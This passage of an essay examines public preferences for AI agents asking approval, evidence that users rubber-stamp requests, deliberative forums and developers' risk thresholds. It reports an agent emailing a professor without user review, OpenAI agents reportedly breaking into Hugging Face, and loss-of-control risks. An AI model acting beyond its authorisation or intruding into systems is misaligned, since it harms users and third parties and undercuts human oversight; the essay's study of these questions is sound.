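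Some averages hide sharp disagreement. In personal finance, 17.0 percent of answers were "the entire amount" and 18.7 percent were "none". A single default for financial agents would therefore seem too restrictive to about one person in six or too permissive to about one in five.

Participants who wanted any automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8 percent of these answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, far below the eight in ten in the Global Dialogues. Part of the gap arises because many of Wheeler's tasks were low-stakes and because people who wanted no automation did not answer. Many of the other answers asked the AI only to help or suggest, which leaves the final step to the person anyway. Still, many people seem to choose being asked for permission when a survey offers it, but fewer think of it themselves. A survey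 that offers the option may overstate how much they would miss being asked.

### When people want to be asked

Stakes alone do not explain when people want an agent to stop. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
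|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Submitting the assignment had the highest stakes, because students would lose marks if the agent submitted the wrong file, yet they were content to let the agent do it. The email was less important, but it reached another person and nobody could take it back. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for review. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning dissatisfaction with an agent for going further than the user would have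 authorised, even if it did the work well.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of reversibility from other differences between the tasks. In the assignment task, the agent only identified the file for the student to submit, whereas in the email task it acted itself. Students also thought the email was the agent's least successful task, which may explain part of the drop in trust. It explains less of the rise of almost two points in their wish to approve. Researchers could isolate reversibility by having the same agent send one email that the user can recall for ten minutes and another that the user cannot recall.

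In the delegation survey, Wheeler and colleagues found that people worried most about privacy in mental health and personal finance. But once the statistical model accounted for trust, expected savings, previous use and other factors, privacy concern had no detectable relation to how much people would delegate. Privacy may still matter, because worries about it may be one reason people trust an agent less. In the model, each point of trust goes with 0.47 points more delegation, so if each extra point of privacy concern lowered trust by 0.2 points, it would reduce delegation by about 0.09 points. That whole effect would be counted under trust, and the coefficient for privacy would be zero.

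An experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, avoids this problem. In it, 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. They had first given the researchers real personal details, including some they would not want the others to know. A third of the participants had to approve every message. For another third, the agent sent messages by itself but stopped for approval when a separate AI model detected sensitive information. The rest could only watch.

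People whose approval was required depending on the risk trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than people who had to approve every action. They also felt more in control, although they actually had less control. Constant requests may make users feel that they are doing the agent's work, while an occasional request alerts them to something that deserves attention.

Risk-dependent approval may also have helped people notice problems. In that group, 68 percent correctly recognised whether the agent had revealed sensitive information, compared with 62 percent of those who approved every message and 58 percent of those who watched. With about 150 people in each group, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. Still, more than a third of the people who approved every message got the answer wrong, even though they saw each message before it went out. A weakness of risk-dependent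 approval is that it depends on the detector, which in this experiment missed about 16 percent of the messages that contained sensitive information. People whose agent had let one of these messages through tended to trust the agent less.

Who is accountable for a mistake also matters. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 448 Microsoft developers described what they wanted AI to do in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models then sorted the answers by how much autonomy each would allow, and the researchers checked a sample. In 74 percent of the answers, the AI could at most produce work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. Another 10 percent let it go ahead unless the developer objects, and 16 percent let it work with almost no human involvement.

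Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work rather than only make suggestions. In the Global Dialogues, three-quarters of the people who used AI daily at work thought automatic refunds for its financial mistakes were very important. Both findings suggest that people want to approve an agent's actions partly to protect themselves from the consequences, which is also part of why they want extra safety from self-driving cars. Refunding the user would not help other people affected by a mistake, such as a professor who receives a bad email.

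People also keep some tasks because they like them. The Microsoft developers were less willing to let AI make decisions in work they enjoyed and identified with, and more willing in work they found mentally demanding. Participants in the delegation survey wanted less automation where they feared it would make their lives less fulfilling. A person who will not let an agent write her code because she enjoys writing it has expressed no opinion about the agent's error rate, so a regulator should not count her refusal as a demand for safety.

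Attitude to risk had a separate influence. Developers who were more comfortable with risk in general accepted more autonomy, as did those with more experience of AI. By contrast, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had found that risk-averse people were slightly more supportive of AI. The two results may be compatible, because a cautious person can support AI and still want it to ask before it acts.

### What users do

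Coding agents have been asking people for permission for some time, so the evidence includes more than stated preferences for being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally requested approval for every command and file change unless the user turned the requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

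Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the requests they received, but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

This conduct does not simply contradict the eight in ten who want agents to ask, because the public was thinking about money and medicine, while the developers were mostly working on code, where they can often undo a mistake. The users of a coding agent are also unusual. Another Anthropic study, based on about 235,000 users, reports that they average 20 hours a week with the tool.

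It is fairer to compare what the same people say and do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-three percent said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

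Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but it does show that people who know about them are not necessarily cautious. Even if a poll found more concern after an accident, it would not show whether people had started to use agents differently.

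Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between 11 kinds of work accounted for only 2 percent. The students, by contrast, treated the email very differently from everything else. Both findings can be right, because a kind of work such as testing or planning includes many harmless actions and a few irreversible ones. Limits may therefore need to apply to particular actions rather than whole kinds of work.

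### Why users stop checking

Anthropic's first explanation for the rise in unapproved sessions is that people learn to trust the agent. Users who have watched it do hundreds of tasks well have good evidence about its error rate, and their frequent interruptions suggest that many are still watching. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. The interruptions are therefore weak evidence of whether users are looking for danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards to compensate.

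Convenience is a simpler explanation. A user who has to approve every command cannot start a long task and go to lunch. Someone who turns off approval requests for this reason accepts more risk to save time. That trade-off is evidence of her attitude to risk, provided she knows how large the risk is.

Fatigue is different, because a tired user who approves a request has not decided to accept anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the kind of rubber-stamping that worried Feng and colleagues to the number of approval requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They warn, for the same reason, that designers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

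An approval rate of 97 percent does not prove fatigue, because a user who checks every request and rejects only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

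The decline is consistent with fatigue, though testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests. But even early in a session, about 83 percent approved the dangerous command, so most of the failures must have another cause. Some testers may not have understood the command. Testers also had no files of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic published the figures to promote a system that replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company has an interest in showing that people check badly, but other evidence supports this, including the many people who missed private details in messages they had approved.

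The last explanation is that individual users don't change, but those who turn off approvals from the start are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose that 1,000 people try a coding agent, and 200 of them turn off approvals from the start. If 60 percent of those 200 and 20 percent of the other 800 are still using it after 750 sessions, then 120 people without approvals and 160 with them remain. The share without approvals has risen from 20 to 43 percent, although no user has changed a setting. Anthropic's figures compare users at different levels of experience, so this kind of self-selection could produce much of the pattern. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from learning.

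On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Users who work without approvals may now have left the default in place, whereas earlier users had chosen to work that way. Newer usage data are therefore weaker evidence of what people prefer.

If users miss most mistakes, asking them first may not be the cautious option. In the flight booking, asking guaranteed a value of 2 only if the user always caught mistakes. If she catches only 13.6 percent of them, as the testers did, asking leads to the loss of 90 in 4.3 percent of cases. Its average value then falls from 2 to about −2, compared with 5 for buying at once.

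Even the cautious user with r(p) = p² would now want the agent to buy the ticket without asking, because asking is worth −90 + 0.957² × 92, or about −6, and buying without asking is worth 0.25. She should prefer to be asked only if she would catch at least 81 percent of the mistakes. People probably notice a wrong flight date more easily than a dangerous command, so the testers' rate may be far too low for this case. But a survey that asks people whether they want to approve an agent's purchases does not measure whether they would read the requests.

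## Public deliberation about AI risks and agents

Most people who tell a pollster that an AI agent should ask before acting have never seen evidence on how carefully users read its requests. They might answer differently if they first learned that testers approved most of the dangerous commands in a coding study, and had time to talk over what that means. *Deliberation* gives people this chance by having selected members of the public receive information about a subject and discuss it with one another before they give a view.

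Organisers of public deliberations hope to avoid several weaknesses of quick surveys. Survey respondents often know little about the subject, answer in seconds and don't have to consider what a policy would cost. Slovic argued that people with no settled preference may form one from the wording of the question. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can only broadly indicate how people would judge particular proposals.

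### How a Deliberative Poll works

One method is Deliberative Polling, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab developed and has used in more than 150 polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes the online version, in which polling firms recruit people who resemble the population and the organisers pay them for their time. Participants complete a survey and receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. They then discuss the proposals in small groups by video. Software runs the meeting and limits each turn to 45 seconds. Each group writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts. At the end, participants retake the survey.

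Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event. The lab therefore often recruits a control group, whose members answer both surveys but do not deliberate. The effect of the event is then

change among participants − change in the control group

In a 2024 forum on AI agents sponsored by Meta, nearly 900 people in five countries deliberated and another 1,033 served as controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Researchers can use a control group to estimate how much deliberating changed people's minds. Suppose that opposition to agents making payments unsupervised rises by 4 points in the control group, perhaps because an accident was in the news, and by 12 points among participants. Deliberating then accounts for 8 of the 12 points. This comparison cannot show whether the briefing participants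 received was fair.

### Ranking risks for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs Global Dialogues, asked 1,000 Americans which risks from language models mattered most to them. OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would join a discussion with participants and respond to the findings. The Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains the process.

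The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks, participants used a website to choose between pairs of statements. Each statement completed a sentence about what the person wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". Participants could also add statements for others to vote on. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five.

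The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The last-place statement was a proposal to remove regulations and "just let it run wild". The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared the average score of each. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, ahead of every category of specific harm. Misuse ranked highest among the harms, and worries about overbearing regulation came last.

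The organisers conclude that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk. But the second-ranked statement called for enough regulation to make AI good for society, which is hard to vote against. A statement about a single danger appeals mainly to people who worry about that danger, so general statements may win most contests even when voters have specific harms in mind.

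The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, and gave the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The question already assumed that AI development would continue, and this rule removed an answer that rejected the assumption. The rankings therefore cannot show how many Americans would have preferred no AI. The Moral Machine similarly did not offer equal treatment as an option, which made a preference look more common than it was.

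Only six participants deliberated in the usual sense. The organisers chose them from volunteers after short interviews, and the six met OpenAI in a roundtable. One said she thought satellite navigation had stopped people from memorising routes, and that she saw herself "falling into that same trap" with ChatGPT. Almost everyone else took part in an unusually open poll, without briefing or discussion.

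The project made six recommendations, including tests of over-reliance and closer monitoring of models after release. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. The rest of its response mostly lists work already under way, such as a network of outside testers and grants to ten teams experimenting with public input. OpenAI did not identify any model or rule it would change because of the findings. It had promised only to take part, consider the findings and respond, and it kept that promise.

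The concern about over-reliance has held up well. The project defined over-reliance to include people withdrawing from decisions and accepting a model's output uncritically. Users of coding agents do both when they approve requests without reading them.

### The industry forum on AI agents

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's Industry-Wide Forum was much closer to full deliberation. In November 2025, 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some answered participants' questions. The forum also drew on findings from the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues.

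The companies wanted feedback on questions the industry was already considering, according to the lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will release agents.

Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as protecting privacy or getting the user's approval before finalising an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred an agent that asks about their cultural norms to one that guesses them from their language or location.

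The Stanford and Meta summaries give no percentages for these conclusions, and neither mentions any product changes that resulted. Participants may also have expected final approval to catch more mistakes than it does, because most of the evidence that users approve requests carelessly dates from 2026, after the forum. Repeating the forum with that evidence in the briefing would show whether people still accept financial agents on the same condition.

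Another forum held that month shows more exactly how opinions changed. 319 Americans considered three proposals about when AI glasses should record (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The proposals correspond roughly to an agent that acts alone, one that asks first, and one that does only what its user tells it to.

| The glasses should … | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
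|---|---|---|---|---|
| always watch and decide alone when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| work out what to record but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| record only when the wearer directs them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

Opposition to glasses that decide alone rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about 2. Most of the rise was matched by a drop in the share of people who had no opinion (down 9.4 points) or were in the middle (down 6.4). Discussion seems mainly to have helped undecided people reach a view, although people who switched sides in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals.

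Asking first was much less popular here than in Global Dialogues, which compared an agent that asks with a faster one that does not. The forum also offered direct control by the wearer, which far more people supported. Since people rated each proposal separately, at least 31 percent supported both asking first and direct control. Recording strangers is very different from paying a bill, so the figures do not apply directly to financial agents. They suggest that support for being asked depends on the alternatives offered.

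In the discussions, participants also raised exceptions that a yes-or-no question would have missed. Some accepted automatic recording in an emergency. Others pointed out that people with disabilities might need glasses that interpret their surroundings continuously, without asking permission each time. A designer could turn these exceptions into conditions for when an agent may act alone.

### Public input to a model's written principles

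OpenAI went further in 2025 and, after consulting the public, changed some of the rules in its Model Spec, a document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English.

OpenAI chose between five and 20 prompts for each participant, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked and commented on four possible replies to each prompt without reading the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where its rules and the public's preferences diverged.

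People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of replies, random rankings would have agreed 50 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

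OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the public's answers and wrote the proposals. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed.

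OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Some proposals clarified the Model Spec's existing intent, while others would have changed its principles. Reviewers also considered dangers that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

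Of the cases described here, this one has the clearest link between public input and a developer's written rules, but OpenAI itself chose the prompts, generated the replies, interpreted the results and decided what to adopt. Participants also worked alone and did not weigh one principle against another, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. In an earlier project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gave the public a more direct role. They gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution of principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*.

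### A talk at Harvard

Learning about a subject can change opinions a great deal, so it matters who provides the information. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

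Before and after a public event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

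That figure overstates how much opinion moved. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 are the midpoints of the 40–60 and 60–80 percent ranges, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

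Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This pattern is consistent with learning, since familiar arguments should have less effect on people who have already considered them. It is also consistent with the audience simply adopting the main speaker's view.

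Without a control group, the study cannot separate these explanations from others. Some people may have felt pressure to give answers the speaker would have liked, even though the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its median estimate before the talk was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023, so the results don't show what a typical American would conclude after the same event. They also don't show whether the change lasted, because the second survey took place immediately afterward.

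Opinion moved the other way in three forums that Stanford held with Meta between 2023 and 2025. The share of participants who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by between 1 and 12 points. The questions differed from those at Harvard, and a person can reasonably expect AI both to improve her daily life and to threaten humanity. But in both cases opinion moved in the direction that the sponsor or speaker might have hoped for. Meta, which sells AI, sponsored the forums, and a man who warns of extinction gave the Harvard talk.

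Researchers could test how much the information matters by randomly assigning half the participants to hear Soares before a critic of his argument and the other half to hear the critic first. They would survey both groups after each speaker. If the two groups' estimates differed by 20 points after the first speaker but by only two after the second, hearing both sides would have removed most of the first speaker's influence. If a large gap remained, the order of speakers could affect the results of even a balanced event.

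### Cost and sample size

Deliberation takes far more time than a poll. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or over 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. For a large developer, money is a smaller obstacle than time. Paying 500 people $30 an hour for ten hours would cost $150,000, before staff and experts. Companies may release new agents faster than organisers can recruit and brief a new panel.

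*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether AI systems could substitute for public deliberation. It used data from a real panel that had deliberated in 2017 on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the panel members' first survey answers and had them debate in groups of six. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or its later changes of opinion. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

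A less drastic option is to let an AI agent speak for each person. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants tried this and two alternatives. In one, they joined a group chat with AI agents designed to behave like humans. In the other, a single agent wrote the policy without their input. The researchers asked participants whether their agent had represented their opinions accurately and whether it had said things they would not say. An agent that misstates its person's views would distort the result even if the sample matched the population perfectly.

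Critics also object that the samples are too small. In a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error for a result near 50 percent is about 98/√n points, or 5.5 points for the 319 people in the forum on AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab's separate deliberation on a Colorado AI law had only 52 participants from Colorado. The margin for a sample of that size is almost 14 points.

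Discussion increases these margins because people in the same group hear the same arguments. If n people deliberate in groups of m, and the answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is only as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 319 participants would count as about 168, and the margin would grow from 5.5 to 7.6 points. Organisers can therefore trust a large majority, such as the 85.5 percent who wanted direct control of their glasses, but should not make much of a narrow one.

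Small samples matter less when the aim is to find out what people care about. A single participant can point out that a rule would make glasses useless to someone who cannot see. Volunteers may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which a larger sample would not correct. This is somewhat less of a concern for the glasses forum, where 58 percent of participants spent no time using AI for work or school.

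### Sponsors and promises

A sponsor can influence the result without interfering in the discussion. It can choose questions that assume its product will go ahead, or ask about privacy settings and leave out failure rates. Outside experts who check the briefing can correct errors and add missing arguments, but this helps little if they have no say over the agenda.

Some organisers have found other ways to set the agenda. The proposals in Stanford's deliberation on the Colorado law came from the law itself. In Snohomish County, a government asked residents about its own use of AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI developers and national governments. It argues that evaluators cannot reassure a developer's rivals if the developer both engages them and defines the risk thresholds they apply. The same objection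 applies to a public panel that a developer recruits to approve its own thresholds. An independent assembly would still need access to the developers' evidence about their systems, and somebody would have to choose its experts.

The remaining objection is that companies can ignore what people say. OpenAI promised only a response in the CIP process, and it kept the final decision in its own consultation. Developers have some grounds for caution about following a panel's conclusions, since the panel may not have seen confidential evidence. OpenAI's reviewers also worried about large-scale effects that participants had not considered. But a developer can use the same reasons to reject any inconvenient result.

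A sponsor could instead commit before the event to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing by a fixed date. OpenAI did part of this by discussing changes it did not adopt in its account of its Model Spec consultation. Governments can make stronger commitments. South Korea's government promised to respect the 2017 panel's decision on the two reactors, and it resumed construction after a majority voted in favour.

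### From deliberation to a number

None of these processes has produced a numerical limit on risk. The Americans who ranked statements for OpenAI compared priorities, and participants in the Stanford forums judged proposals about approval and control. The Model Spec consultation was about what a chatbot should say, so it did not involve failure rates. The Harvard survey produced a number, but it was an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, not the level of risk respondents would accept.

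The organisers did not ask for a risk limit, so their results don't show that deliberation can't produce one. A panel could test this using the earlier example of a town whose residents let agents make payments, with a briefing that also covers how often tired users miss mistakes. Participants would state the highest failure rate they would accept before and after the discussion, and a control group would answer both times without deliberating.

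Such a panel could also test whether deliberation makes people less sensitive to wording. Half the participants would answer questions about successful payments and half about failed ones. Suppose the two groups' median limits before deliberation are one failure in 2,000 and one in 300. If they move to one in 900 and one in 800, the discussion has removed most of the effect of the wording, and a regulator could reasonably start from a limit in that range. If they don't change, participants may have learned a lot about payments without settling how much risk they accept.

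## Who sets acceptable risk, and the arguments for asking the public

Even if a public panel agreed on a range of acceptable failure rates, someone would still have to decide whether to make it the limit. In older industries, officials usually decide and consult the public at certain stages. Developers of the most capable AI models still mostly set their own limits.

### Limits for aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars

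Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how other industries limit risk. Regulators derived the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. Engineers assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways and divided the existing risk among them:

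(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

European regulators call the figure of 100 arbitrary in their guidance. The calculation only holds new aircraft to the safety that older ones had already achieved, and no part of it depends on what passengers would accept. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so an aircraft that just met it for all 100 would have a catastrophic failure once every 10 million flight-hours on average.

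The UK's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that one plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Public argument helped bring about this scheme. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it regarded as tolerable. Officials at the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, still chose the levels, but they now had to defend them publicly. They published them in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

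The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard in words instead of a number. The government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Before the Act, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked for views on three possible standards, including one based on the average driver, and left the choice to ministers. The Act also requires ministers to consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety. These organisations know the subject well, but their replies are not a sample of public opinion.

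Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to give an AI regulator one obvious standard to borrow. *Responsible Scaling*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a survey of how often various authorities will tolerate accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The limits range from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Some of this millionfold difference may come from what each limit covers, but precedent alone does not determine how safe AI should be.

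### What AI developers have written down

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks from their AI would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers with 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, expect a complete risk tolerance to include both a severity and a probability, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

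No company had published a tolerance of this kind. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse of its models, but none for losing control of them. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models and called its thresholds for them exploratory. These companies were vaguest about the danger most specific to agents, that the AI itself does something nobody wanted.

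The table shows each company's score for defining a risk tolerance and, as one part of that, its score for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators about the tolerance.

| Company | Defining a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 0% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% |
| Magic | 9% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 0% |
| G42 | 7% | 0% |
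| Microsoft | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 7% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 3% | 0% |
| Naver | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 3% | 0% |

Google DeepMind earned even its 10 percent for mentioning published research and information shared in industry forums, not for consulting the public. The scores cover only what companies have written in these policies, so a company may consult more widely than its score suggests. OpenAI, for example, has consulted the public about how its models should behave, though not about how much risk it may take.

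Newer policies have changed the checks on companies more than how companies choose their limits. Anthropic's policy used to require it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped that commitment in 2026 and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that it would fall behind if it acted alone. It did not weaken its existing safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its board, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review but none on public consultation.

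To cross one of OpenAI's thresholds, a model had to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", a vague requirement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, outside experts could not tell whether they had crossed it, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The next month OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. A company that revises a limit as its product gets close to it may have learned something, or may simply want to release the product. Stelling and colleagues argue that a published tolerance would help outsiders tell which, because they could see whether the accepted risk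 had gone up.

Governments have started to give these policies legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Companies may have a reason to keep their policies vague unless the state demands detail, because a precise promise is easier to break. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance around the world.

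### An agent that can freeze a stranger's account

The arguments over who should decide are easier to compare with a single example. Suppose an agent pays bills for a million people. The agent can recall a payment that looks fraudulent, which leads the recipient's bank to freeze her account for several days. Recalling a fraudulent payment saves the user $500. Recalling an honest one costs the user $10 in wasted time and the recipient $900, because she misses her rent.

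If p is the probability of fraud, an agent that counts only its user's gains and losses should recall the payment when

500p > 10(1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above about 2 percent. If the agent also counts the recipient's loss, the 10 becomes 910 and the threshold rises to about 65 percent. The thresholds differ so much because the recipient bears nearly all the loss from a mistake, as the contractor did when an agent made a false accusation.

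### Consent and the people who bear the risk

The case for public control rests on the consent of the people exposed to the risk. A surgeon needs a patient's consent before operating, even if the surgeon understands the risks much better. The recipient of a payment has not consented to anything and may not know that the agent exists. No company could ask every possible recipient in advance, so a collective decision is the closest substitute for individual consent. An expert can estimate how often the agent will freeze an honest person's account, but has no special authority to decide how many of these mistakes are acceptable to prevent one fraud.

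Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that if a few companies' models make decisions for millions of people, those companies' risk attitudes will matter far more than any individual's. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they have no such power over a developer. Companies already accept some risk on the public's behalf whenever they release a model, so leaving the public out lets the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

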